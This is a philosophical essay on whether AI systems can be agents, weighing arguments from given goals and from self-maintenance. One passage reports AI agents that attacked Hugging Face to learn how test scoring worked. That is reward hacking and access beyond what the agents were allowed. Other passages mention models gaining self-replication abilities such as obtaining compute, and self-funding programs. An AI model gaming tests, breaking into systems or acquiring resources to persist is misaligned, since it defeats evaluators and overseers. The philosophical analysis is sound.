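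In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing discussed the objection that a machine can do only what someone knows how to order it to do. His better reply was that nobody can be sure his own "original work" didn't grow from a seed that his teachers planted. He also replied that machines often surprised him, but this is weaker, since dice surprise us too. Turing also suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. Its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it, so the machine would no longer be doing only what someone knew how to order.

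Engineers now train AI systems in roughly this way. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say the idea that algorithms can yield only what people build into them is increasingly out of date. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and found moves new to human experts. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input, though they had decided that it should try to win at chess. AlphaZero is a good answer to Lovelace about how a machine reaches its goals, but it doesn't show that a machine can originate goals. Turing's remark about teachers is relevant here, because teachers and parents give us many of our goals as well as our ideas.

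### The parity argument and the sleeper's robot

No one chooses to feel hunger or to want company. Upbringing teaches us to want good marks or a tidy house, and culture teaches us to want a career. In Montreal the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI systems to stricter standards than humans, because biology and socialization shape us too. We can turn his warning into a parity argument:

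1. Human ends come from genes, upbringing and culture.
2. If a system can't be an agent when all its ends come from outside it, then humans are not agents.
3. Humans are agents.
4. So a system can be an agent even if all its ends come from outside it.

Dennett's story of the robot and its sleeping owner supports this argument. In the story, you want to see the year 2401 and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule for some four hundred years. You can't rely on your distant descendants to look after you. You could put the capsule in a building with a good supply of energy, but someone might run a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves out of danger.

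Since you will be asleep, the robot must make its own plans. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, so it will have to decide when to compete with those robots and when to cooperate. Everything it does is ultimately meant to keep you alive, but it may spend a century on a project you never thought of. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you for a different mission.

Dennett's main concern was whether the robot's states have only borrowed meaning, but we can ask the same about its goals. If the robot's goals are really yours because they all derive from the one you gave it, then our goals may really belong to our genes. Dennett took from Richard Dawkins the idea that natural selection built our bodies as "survival machines" for genes. He later wrote in *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994) that he was astonished that so many philosophers dismissed this as too radical,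 when the biology was not even controversial.

However, the biology doesn't fully establish parity between us and the robot. Genes don't want anything, and what natural selection favoured can differ from what an animal is trying to do. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos evolved to do this because it gets rid of rivals for food, but the chick knows nothing about rivals. Similarly, people want sex because their ancestors' desire for it led to children, but many use contraception. So a critic can say that our basic ends came from outside us but, unlike the robot's, not from someone who had them first.

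### Designed people

We can test whether this matters by imagining people whose ends did come from someone else. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele describes a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Diana knows the laws and the present state of the world. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she puts together a zygote in a woman called Mary, atom by atom. The zygote grows into Ernie, a sane and thoughtful man. Thirty years later he weighs his options and does what brings about the event. Mele's zygote argument runs:

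1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, he is no different from anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Philosophers have attacked both premises. In *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer (2011) discusses a version in which Ernie's parents conceive him in the ordinary way, but with a specific plan for what he will do. Fischer finds their intentions irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. Other critics accept that Ernie isn't responsible but think Diana's plan makes him different from the rest of us. Mickelson suggests that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself, which would make everyone unfree, whether or not the universe is deterministic. In *It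 was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, Cova argues that ordinary people's reactions to such cases don't support Mele's argument.

These philosophers disagree about whether Ernie acts freely, but they assume that he acts. If having a designer removed his agency, anyone who denies that he is responsible could simply point out that he didn't do anything. Mele does stipulate that Ernie deliberates and acts, but nobody seems to find this inconsistent with his having a designer.

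Ernie's case is an imperfect test of goal dependence, because Diana may not have given him a desire for the event she wanted. Suppose instead that Diana wants a bridge, and makes a zygote that will grow into a woman whose overriding aim is to build it. The woman raises money, argues with engineers and learns to weld. We may doubt that she is free, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't build the bridge, or that Diana builds it through her as one drives a nail with a hammer. The woman would also still be acting when she ate, even if Diana had chosen which foods she likes.

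Derk Pereboom's four cases help to show where a manipulator does threaten someone's agency. In each, a man called Plum decides to commit a murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes the kind of case Pereboom starts with, in which manipulators cause a person's every decision by stimulating the brain from moment to moment. In the second case, scientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to be selfish. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between the cases is big enough to make him responsible in the others.

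If scientists produce each of Plum's decisions as he makes it, he looks like Frankfurt's spider when the boy is moving its legs, and we may well doubt that he is acting at all. That doubt doesn't arise if the scientists programmed him as an infant and then left him alone. The threat to his agency seems to come from someone controlling him while he acts, not from someone having given him his goals. A coding agent is much like the programmed Plum. Its trainers shaped it and its user gave it a task, but neither picks each command.

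Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, similarly separates agency from responsibility. He discusses Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä's view that robots can't be morally responsible because other agents gave them their characters. Gudmunsen agrees that design usually undermines autonomy, by which he means self-government, because the designer's actions are usually the source of what the system does. He thinks engineers could avoid this by letting artificial systems evolve. But he also thinks a system can be an agent without self-government, as long as it interacts systematically with its surroundings and has some way of representing things and being motivated.

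The thought experiments count against the premise that an end someone else gave us can't be our own, or at least against the premise that an agent must have an end of its own in that sense. They give less support to the claim that AI systems *are* agents, because Ernie and Plum have human minds, and we would have counted them as agents if we had never heard of their designers. The thought experiments don't show whether a language model has enough of what makes Ernie and Plum agents.

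### Ends and subgoals

Someone might grant that an agent can start with goals it was given but insist that it must be able to do more than find ways to achieve them. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems, whose freedom is limited to forming subgoals and carrying out plans. Humans and other natural agents also form and change their end goals. According to Chai and Railton, fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar circumstances, but an animal that can change its goals copes better when circumstances change. They don't conclude that AI systems are not agents, and they are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner an agent with very limited abilities.

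Subgoals can take a system far from anything its makers wanted. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get passing scores on test tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published that August, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scoring worked, not stealing the answers.

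The incident shows that AI systems can form subgoals that nobody assigned and that their makers would have forbidden. It doesn't show that the systems had ends beyond the ones they were given, since finding out how the scoring works is a step towards a passing score. Similarly, an office worker who breaks into a filing cabinet to learn how her employer calculates bonuses has chosen a seriously wrong means, but her end may still be only a larger bonus.

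It is less clear who gave the agents the goal of getting a passing score. The testers presumably wanted to learn what the agents could do, and they couldn't learn that from a score an agent got by cheating. The attack can be described either as the agents pursuing something their makers never wanted for its own sake, or as the agents pursuing what their makers wanted but had described badly.

Subgoals can also turn into ends. John Stuart Mill pointed out that people first want money for what it will buy and sometimes come to want it for itself. Training could have a similar effect. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt. The robot may learn to sweep dirt under the rug and keep doing so after the rewards stop. The engineers wanted a clean room, not one that only looks clean, so it would be misleading to say they passed on an end of their own. Even if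 they gave the robot this end by accident, it can still be the robot's own, just as a child's vanity is the child's own even if the parents caused it by accident. If training does produce ends in this way, the claim that people gave AI systems all their ends is either false or true only in a sense that also applies to children.

### Changing one's ends

A man whose parents raised him to take over the family farm may decide to become a nurse instead. Dennett thinks that people can likewise learn to ignore the "goal" of preserving their genes and choose their own highest good. AI systems seem unable to replace the goals they were given in this way, and that ability is a large part of what we mean by self-government.

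Requiring agents to be able to change their ends through reflection is too strict. A cat can't ask itself whether hunting is worthwhile, and a toddler can't reconsider her love of biscuits, yet both act. Their ends may change as they get older, but not through reflection.

The farmer's son has reasons for becoming a nurse that depend on other things he cares about. Perhaps he likes looking after people because his mother did. If he had to choose those ends too before they could count as his, he would need earlier ends to choose them by, and he could never begin. Choosing all of one's ends is close to the self-creation that Mickelson finds missing in Ernie, and no one has it. A more sensible requirement is that someone can revise some of his ends in light of others.

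This requirement doesn't rule out machines. Dennett's robot would meet it if another robot gave it reasons to abandon its owner and it weighed them against its mission. A present-day coding agent may also drop a task because completing it would require something that its training has made it avoid. A sceptic can object that the agent is only weighing one given end against another, but the same may be true of the farmer's son.

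A better reason to think current systems fall short is that changes to their goals often don't last. The man will probably still want to be a nurse next year. If a user persuades a language model to adopt a different goal, the model's weights usually stay the same, and the next conversation starts where the first one did. Memory files can carry a changed goal forward, though someone can also delete them. Current systems therefore revise their goals only in a shallow way, but this is because of how engineers build them, not because of who gave them their first goals.

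### A designer with a purpose

Critics of parity between humans and AI systems can still object that AI systems, unlike humans, have makers who wanted something from them. Gudmunsen distinguishes two senses in which something can have a design. A frog's long tongue is for catching flies although no one intended it to be, whereas an AI system has its function because someone intended it. He thinks only the second kind of design could threaten autonomy, since if the first kind did, it would threaten ours too.

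But some parents also have a purpose in mind when they have a child. Some have conceived a child partly so that its cells could save a sick brother or sister. László Polgár, a Hungarian psychologist, decided before his daughters were born that he would raise them to be prodigies, and the family later settled on chess. His daughter Judit became the strongest woman player in history. Her father's plan partly explains why she wanted to win at chess, but the desire was still hers. One could reply that she already had a child's ordinary desires and could have given up chess. Those are good points, but neither concerns the fact that her father had a purpose for her.

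We can test whether a designer's purpose rules out agency by imagining two robots that are identical down to the last atom. An engineer built one to deliver medicine, and the other came together by accident in a scrapyard. Both go round obstacles, ask for directions and try another door when the first is locked. If a designer's purpose rules out agency, the scrapyard robot may be an agent while the engineer's robot is not, which is hard to believe when the same inner causes produce the same behaviour in both. Some theories, such as Dretske's, do make a system's history important, but if anything they favour the engineer's robot. It may have learned what a door is, whereas the scrapyard robot has no past from which its states could have got their meaning.

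People may be troubled by given goals mainly because nothing seems to be at stake for the machine. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, proposed that an agent's behaviour must aim at outcomes that matter to the agent itself. She found only a rudimentary form of this in systems that learn from rewards, because their designers specify what counts as a reward. A deer that finds no water will die, while a coding agent that fails a test doesn't seem to be any worse off. Some philosophers conclude that an end is a system's own only if it arises from the system's keeping itself in existence. But a system could meet this condition even if someone else gave it its ends. Diana could have made a creature that had to find water to survive, and finding it would matter to that creature as much as it does to the deer.

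## Whether a system that others must keep running can be an agent

Some philosophers and biologists think that a thirsty deer acts and a coding agent doesn't because only the deer has to keep itself alive. Their argument relies on maintenance dependence:

1. An agent keeps itself in existence, at least partly through what it does.
2. AI systems do not keep themselves in existence, because people power, repair and house them.
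3. So AI systems are not agents.

The second premise is roughly true for now. Sumner's copies of Claude would have stopped at once if someone had shut down the computers they ran on, and none of the code they wrote kept those computers running. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

### Three conditions and a bacterium

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description they expect to be uncontroversial. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient. Their main example of a system that meets all three is a bacterium swimming towards food.

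The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium is a unit whether or not anyone groups its parts, because its chemical reactions produce the molecules that keep those reactions going and the membrane that holds everything together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. This gives Barandiaran and his colleagues an answer to Abel and colleagues, who hold that we choose where an agent's boundary lies. Abel and colleagues could still ask who decides which processes to look at.

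The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. This is surprisingly hard to define. We can't require an agent to supply the energy for its movements, because a gliding bird supplies very little. Nor can we just look for what influences what during the movement, since a woman who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as one who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker, which is that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its surroundings interact. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment, a simplified version of their equations is:

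dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetric, since how fast each side changes depends on the state of both. The third is asymmetric because, for certain periods, the agent's own state changes p, which stands for some of the conditions that govern the interaction. When the diver pushes off with her legs, she changes p from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. A bacterium changes p by altering how its flagella (the threads that propel it) turn, so that it moves toward higher concentrations of sugar instead of drifting.

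The third condition is normativity, which means that the system itself must supply a standard by which it can succeed or fail. Planets don't meet this condition, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they aren't her actions, because they don't serve any goal or follow any norm of hers. For the bacterium, sugar is good because it keeps the cell's chemistry going, and poison is bad because it stops that chemistry.

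A system can meet some of these conditions without the others. When a cat pulls her kitten close on a cold night, the kitten is an individual and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the cat is doing the warming.

The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on some of the others and supports others in turn. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that keep some of those processes going. Barandiaran and his colleagues think that being alive is enough for agency, at least for organisms that have to regulate their surroundings, but they deny that an agent must be alive. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or habits instead of chemical reactions, so they leave room for an artificial agent without a metabolism.

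The theory is attractive because it explains where a simple creature's goals come from without mentioning a designer, an observer or a mind. A broken thermostat is bad for the people in the room, but a bacterium that finds no sugar is itself worse off, whether or not anyone is watching. Standards of success may still have other sources.

Bergerot applied three conditions almost the same as these to reinforcement learning, including her requirement that outcomes matter to the agent itself. According to Facal, she also found a rudimentary form of the other two, since the program is distinct from its environment and affects it. But the program's identity depends on its architecture, and designers limit what it can do. She thought that measuring "empowerment", or how much control a system has over its environment, strengthens the second condition, but only by shifting attention from goals to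 control. She concluded that current AI systems have some dimensions of agency to a limited degree.

According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), evaluation in reinforcement learning is at least part of the system's continuing interaction with its environment, even though the reward comes from outside. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that such systems meet the conditions for minimal agency, so his conditions can't include self-maintenance. He and Bergerot could agree on everything these systems do.

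### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They conclude that the models fail the first and third and partly fail the second.

"Transforming Agency" argues that a language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because people make and maintain it and its own activity doesn't affect it. The model also fails the normativity condition, because nothing it does puts it at risk and the measure of error used in training is external to its operation. The paper says the model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. The model waits for a prompt and then produces an output much as a ball rolls down a slope, but that output becomes part of its next input, so a model with tools and a memory can partly change the conditions that shape its later outputs.

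They compare the basic model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and pursues his aim by leaving himself notes and photographs. This comparison supports AI agency more than they intend. Leonard plainly acts when he follows his notes, so losing one's memory between steps doesn't rule out agency. They would presumably reply that Leonard, unlike the model, has a living body and something to lose.

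Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. In their view, it carries out operations whose purpose people define, whereas an agent defines its own actions. In Montreal, Barandiaran suggested that contemporary AI may be intelligence without agency. Floridi describes it the opposite way, as agency without intelligence, though much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of agency.

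Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model can find mistakes in its earlier output when asked but never notices them unprompted. Sumner's software corrected many of its own errors without anyone pointing them out. They can accept this and keep their main claim, that the model has nothing at stake, because an accountant can correct a client's books without having anything at stake in them.

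A harder problem for those who tie agency to self-maintenance is that people often act in ways that don't help keep them alive. A prisoner on hunger strike is certainly acting, even though her body is wasting away as a result. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that human beings maintain more than their bodies. Each of us is also a "mesh of habits", and we keep those habits up by acting on them. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is sustaining herself as a philosopher, and we could say that the prisoner is sustaining herself as a rebel.

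That is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude. Suppose a coding agent keeps a memory file about how it works, which it follows and updates. Its way of working then persists partly because of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this is a very thin kind of self-maintenance, since most of the system's dispositions are in weights that its work never changes. This is a good reply for present systems, but engineers could build a system whose weights changed as it worked. The prisoner's fast is hard to count as an action unless self-maintenance includes keeping up one's habits as well as one's body, and a machine might be capable of self-maintenance in that broader sense.

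### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, however large it is and even if it controls a robot. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

Most importantly, organisms manufacture themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the controlled chemistry inside the cell. The membrane maintains that chemistry by regulating what goes in and out, and it is made of the proteins and fats that metabolism produced. Each part of the cycle exists because of the others. Jaeger thinks this gives every organism a first goal, to stay alive, which nobody had to give it. An algorithm, by contrast, always acts on behalf of the people who supply its objective, data and computer.

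The second difference is that computers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Cells don't separate the two, because a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, so the "software" helps build the machine that runs it.

Jaeger also holds that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm's "small world" consists entirely of well-defined data. He returned to the theme in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024). According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, they argue that organisms have to work out what is relevant in a situation, and that algorithms have no such problem. A deer, for example, must notice a snapping twig and ignore the leaves around it.

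Coding agents make this last difference less clear. A user who complains that a web page "feels slow" has not given the agent a well-defined problem, and the agent must find out which of several thousand files are relevant. Jaeger could answer that the files are already strings of exact symbols and that training settled in advance what would count as relevant. But his argument would then depend on the claims that the symbols mean nothing to the machine and that its goals came from others. These are the arguments from content dependence and goal dependence again, and neither concerns who keeps the machine running.

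Jaeger's argument from self-manufacture is more distinctive. He accepts that a computer can simulate a system that produces itself, and notes that people have known how to do this since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. But he thinks that such a simulation would almost certainly be incomplete and would not be alive. Simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, but simulating a calculation does carry it out. Jaeger treats agency as being like wetness, because he thinks it depends on a physical system making its own parts, while a functionalist such as Köhler treats it as more like calculation, because what matters on that view is the role that a system's states play. Even an accurate description of how cells make themselves doesn't settle which of them is right.

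Jaeger's conclusion applies only to algorithms. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

### Persisting without help

Another version of the requirement comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, living things persist by predicting what their surroundings will do to them and acting to make those predictions come true. Some supporters apply this to agency, holding that a thing is agent-like to the degree that it persists without help when its environment disturbs it. They conclude that systems which people build, maintain and support are powerful tools and not really agents.

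The test relies on an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Markov blanket. This is a boundary that screens off the inside of a system from the outside:

P(inside, outside | boundary) = P(inside | boundary) × P(outside | boundary)

Once we know the state of the boundary, we learn nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. Suppose a cell has a surface receptor that is on 90 per cent of the time when there is sugar nearby, and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. Inside the cell, the level of some chemical is high 80 per cent of the time when the receptor is on, and 20 per cent of the time when it is off. If we know only that there is sugar nearby, the chance that the level is high is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent. If we know only that there is no sugar, it is 26 per cent, so knowing about the sugar helps us predict the level. But if we already know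 that the receptor is on, the chance is 80 per cent with or without sugar.

Supporters of active inference divide the boundary between a system and its surroundings into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For them, an agent is first of all a lasting boundary of this kind.

Boundaries of this kind are common. Even a rock seems to have a Markov blanket, because its surface stands between its middle and the weather. One answer is that a rock has no real interior, because a push on its surface passes straight through and the middle can't respond in its own way. Black holes are a difficult case here, as they were for looser accounts of goals. A coding agent has a stronger claim to an interior than a rock does, because information reaches it through its inputs, it affects the world through its outputs, and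 a great deal happens in between. So the formula doesn't distinguish a coding agent from a bacterium, and the test excludes the coding agent only because of the words "without help".

Supporters also claim that anything that persists in this way must be able to observe its environment and learn about it. One objection is that a species of bacterium living in water that never changes would probably lose its sensors over many generations, because sensors use energy. It would still feed, repair its membrane and divide, so it would be very good at persisting, but it would behave less like an agent than its ancestors did. A defender can reply that the bacterium is bad at persisting after all, since it would die if the water did change. But then the degree to which it is an agent depends on how it would cope with disturbances that never happen.

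Another objection is that a system can do harm without trying to preserve itself. Suppose a company connects a program that predicts what people will watch to one that chooses what to show them, and sets the combined system to keep viewing time high. The system might distort what millions of people see and believe, even though it would have no drive to protect itself and anyone with access could switch it off. Supporters of the test call such systems dangerous tools. That is consistent, but it means we can't use the test to decide which systems to worry about.

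This objection also suggests why agency and self-preservation seem to belong together. Until recently, every agent we knew of had evolved by natural selection, and animals that didn't look after themselves left few descendants. Those agents would therefore be good at surviving even if survival had nothing to do with what makes them agents. Engineers can separate agency from self-preservation by looking after a system themselves.

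### Ventilators, lice and maize

We can read the requirement that an agent maintain itself in at least three ways. The strictest reading, that an agent needs no help at all, is wrong because it excludes people who are agents but depend on others to survive. A novelist who can't breathe on her own after a spinal injury would die within minutes if someone unplugged her ventilator, but she is halfway through a new book, which she types with her eyes. A newborn baby would die without someone to feed it and keep it warm, yet it turns its head towards the breast and sucks. An astronaut on a space station depends on rockets for her food.

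Making agency a matter of degree doesn't help much. It would mean that the astronaut became less of an agent as her rocket climbed, and that the novelist became less of one in the accident, even if she still wrote as well as before.

A defender may say that "help" shouldn't include what a thing gets from its normal environment. The astronaut could then count as an agent because she can breathe unaided on Earth. But a baby's normal environment includes a caregiver, and a coding agent's includes the technicians who run its data centre, so their work wouldn't count as help either.

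Parasites raise a further question about what counts as help. A head louse lives on human blood and usually dies within a day or two of leaving the scalp, yet it crawls, grips and bites, and seems to act as much as any other insect. If the host doesn't count as helping because the louse takes what it needs, then a program that stole its computing time would also persist without help, and it would stop being an agent if its victim decided to let it stay.

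On a weaker reading, an agent has to do *some* of its own maintenance. This is closer to the view of Barandiaran and his colleagues, who require only that an agent's adjustments help to maintain some of its processes. They also allow that an agent may depend on a community of other agents to develop. And they define agency for one interaction at a time, so the novelist can be the agent of her writing even though she isn't the agent of her breathing. Barandiaran likewise writes in *Transforming Agency* that when a nurse takes care of him, the nurse's work serves his needs but isn't his action.

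All our examples pass this test. The novelist digests her food, the baby sucks milk, the astronaut mends a pump and the louse bites. A crop plant such as maize also passes, because it builds its leaves from air, water and sunlight. Whether plants act is controversial, but if maize doesn't act, that isn't because it fails to maintain itself.

The weaker reading doesn't help the sceptic, because some machines satisfy it too. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, and a coding agent may delete old files before the disk fills up. The sceptic could follow Jaeger and insist that agents must make their own parts. But suppose surgeons gradually replaced the novelist's organs, and finally her brain cells, with devices that technicians service. By the end, no part of her repairs itself, but she still plans her chapters and argues with her editor. It is hard to believe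 that she stopped being an agent when her last living cell was replaced. Jaeger would probably deny that the devices could keep her thinking. If he is right, self-manufacture matters to agency only because thinking requires it.

The remaining possibility is that an agent must belong to a *kind* of thing that maintains itself. This explains why the ventilator doesn't seem to matter, since human beings usually breathe without one. It also allows for babies and astronauts, and for lice if living off a host counts as maintaining oneself. But it gets domesticated species wrong. Maize kernels stay on the cob inside a tight husk, so when a cob falls, its seedlings come up in a clump and choke one another. Without farmers, the crop would soon disappear. The broad-breasted turkey is a clearer example for anyone who doubts that maize acts. Breeders have made these turkeys so heavy that they generally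 can't mate, and farmers have to inseminate them artificially. Yet a turkey pecking at grain is acting just as its wild cousins do, and it would be strange if its being an agent depended on how other turkeys breed.

This reading also excludes too much by definition. A unique robot that mined its own metal and replaced its own worn parts would be a better example of self-maintenance than any turkey, but it would belong to no self-maintaining kind unless we counted it as a kind by itself.

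### A program that pays its own bills

The premise that AI systems can't keep themselves running may soon be false. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in tests up to the third quarter of 2025, models were improving at several of the abilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining their own computing power. These tests took place only in controlled, simplified environments.

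Some researchers are trying to build programs that support themselves. They often use a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes an earlier program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that pays for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles to people. Suzuki's own program runs on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and Suzuki takes its standard of individuality from Barandiaran and his colleagues. The program contains a tiny neural network with 416 weights, which a formula derives from a secret key. At every step, the blockchain checks that the weights still match the key and rejects the step if someone has substituted different ones.

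In an extension of the experiment, the program also pays a "metabolic cost" each cycle. It counts as alive only while its key is valid, its record is growing and its balance is above zero. The resemblance to a metabolism is still slight, because the fee makes the program spend money but not earn it. Suzuki also acknowledges that whoever runs the host computer can stop or seize the program.

Suppose someone goes further and builds a program that draws weather charts, sells them online and rents its own servers with the proceeds. Imagine that until yesterday its owner collected the same income and paid the same bills, and that today she gave the program control of the account and set up automatic payments. If the program works exactly as it did before, it is hard to see how this change could have made it an agent. Covering its own costs does not even distinguish it from the drinks machine in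 Dennett's example, which probably also takes in more than its electricity costs. Nor does agency require earning one's keep, since a man who lives on his grandmother's fortune acts just as much as a man who earns his rent.

The case is different if the program manages its money. It might respond to low funds by drawing more charts, dropping customers who pay late and moving to a cheaper server. This would be evidence of goal-directed behaviour and perhaps of something like beliefs and desires. But the evidence would be just as good if the program managed a charity's money and the charity paid for its servers, because the evidence for agency comes from what the program can do. Paying for its own servers would only make the program more independent.

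Running out of money probably wouldn't be bad for a program that manages its own survival, though someone who accepts the biological view may object that such a program has something at stake, unlike one managing a charity's budget. Suzuki's program can't continue with an empty balance because he wrote a rule that stops it, much as a character in a video game dies when its health points reach zero. If somebody restored the balance and the last saved state, the program could presumably carry on, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart and can't be revived by adding sugar to the water.

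Engineers could make the program more like the bacterium by having its memory decay unless it kept earning. It would then have more to lose, but it might still choose its customers and servers in the same way. This suggests that self-maintenance may help explain how things can be good or bad *for* a system, which is a separate question from whether the system acts.

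## Which thing would be the agent: model, program, group or human-machine whole

During the Bun project, something discarded a batch of unsaved code. If that was an action, something performed it, but "Claude did it" could refer to several things. It could mean the trained model, which is a fixed set of numbers, or one running copy of it. It could also mean that copy together with the program, tools and files around it, or all the copies together, or even the copies and Sumner. The choice affects what we count as the agent's goal, its memory and its action:

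| Candidate | Its goal | Its memory | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | None in particular | What it learned in training, but nothing about this project | Produced both the code and the command that discarded it |
| One running copy | To finish its own share of the translation | The text of its own run | Issued a command |
| That copy with its program, tools and files | The same | Also the shared translation guide | Discarded another copy's work |
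| All the copies together | To translate the whole of Bun | The files and every run | Undid some of its own work |
| The copies and Sumner | To have a working Bun in Rust | Also whatever Sumner remembered | Made a mistake, then banned the commands that caused it |

The trained model by itself is a poor candidate for the agent. It does nothing until somebody runs it, and then it may run for thousands of customers with conflicting aims, which makes it more like a skill that many workers share than like a worker.

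It is hard to say what counts as a single running copy of a language model. The model keeps no record between requests, so different steps of a run can happen on different computers. They belong to one run because the surrounding program passes along the same growing text. If an engineer duplicates that text halfway through and continues from both versions, there are two runs with the same past. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly imagined people dividing in two. We might not know which later person was the original, but we wouldn't conclude that the original had never done anything.

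### Whether a language model agent is one thing

For Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, the difficulty of saying which thing is the agent is a reason to doubt that these systems are agents in the normal sense. They list four conditions that a thing must meet before we can credit it with reasoning or planning:

- Identifiability: we can tell what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its surroundings.
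- Continuity: it remains the same agent throughout a run.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent from one run to the next, and small disturbances don't turn it into something else.
- Consistency: its aims, its actions and our descriptions of it don't contradict one another.

People meet these conditions because they have bodies and unified minds, and companies meet them because of stable legal practices. According to Perrier and Bennett, systems built on language models have difficulty meeting them because the models keep no record between requests, can answer the same question differently each time, can produce very different output after small changes in wording, and interact with the world only through text.

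In their view, adding a memory doesn't fix the first fault, because the model never changes and only receives more text. But if the agent is the model together with its files, changing the files changes the agent. Similarly, a woman has memories even though many parts of her body store none.

The second fault also seems less serious than one might think. Running the same prompt twice is like returning a chess player to the start of a game to see whether she opens differently. We can't do this to people, so we never find out how much their choices would vary. If the player did open differently, we would still think she had chosen her opening each time.

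Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem. If one paragraph from a stranger can make a system abandon a rule it has followed all week, the rule was probably never a settled aim. People are suggestible too, but they don't usually give up their main aims because someone rephrased a question. Still, acting doesn't require settled aims. A toddler may want a biscuit, then a ball, then the biscuit again, and she acts each time she reaches for one.

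Perrier and Bennett also point out that two systems can share a model but use different or partly overlapping memory stores, which makes it unclear whether there are two agents or one. This may be a problem for someone who has to decide which system to switch off. But a thing can exist without a sharp boundary, as Mont Blanc does even though no line on the ground marks where it ends.

Their remark about companies suggests a partial remedy. If legal practice can give a company a stable identity, engineering practice might do the same for an AI system, for example by keeping the same version of the model and giving each system its own memory. Perrier and Bennett would reply that the model would still be unpredictable. They suspect that engineers can't remove this unpredictability without losing some of the versatility that makes language models useful. They don't object to using the systems,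 but want developers to measure how well each one keeps its identity.

### A predictor and its controller

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes another way in which these systems lack unity. The "cut" is the boundary between the language model and the program that runs it. The name alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds. The program supplies the tools and determines which parts of the model's earlier work to include in its input, how often to retry after an error and when to stop. The two exchange only text, in a format that the program can read.

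Brains don't have such a boundary. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a walker upright while higher ones influence where she goes, and signals pass between them constantly. Animals evolved to predict things because prediction helped them control what they did. A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then connect its predictions to tools. As a result, changing the format of the instructions or stored memories can change what the system does, even if the meaning stays the same. Training the model through trial and error doesn't remove the boundary if a separate program still controls memory and when the system stops.

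Whether something counts as an action can depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Suppose the program running the model ends every run after 200 steps, and one run ends with a bug still unfixed. If the agent is only the running copy of the model, something outside it interrupted its work. If the agent is the copy and the program together, it stopped itself, though this seems involuntary, like fainting, rather than a decision to give up.

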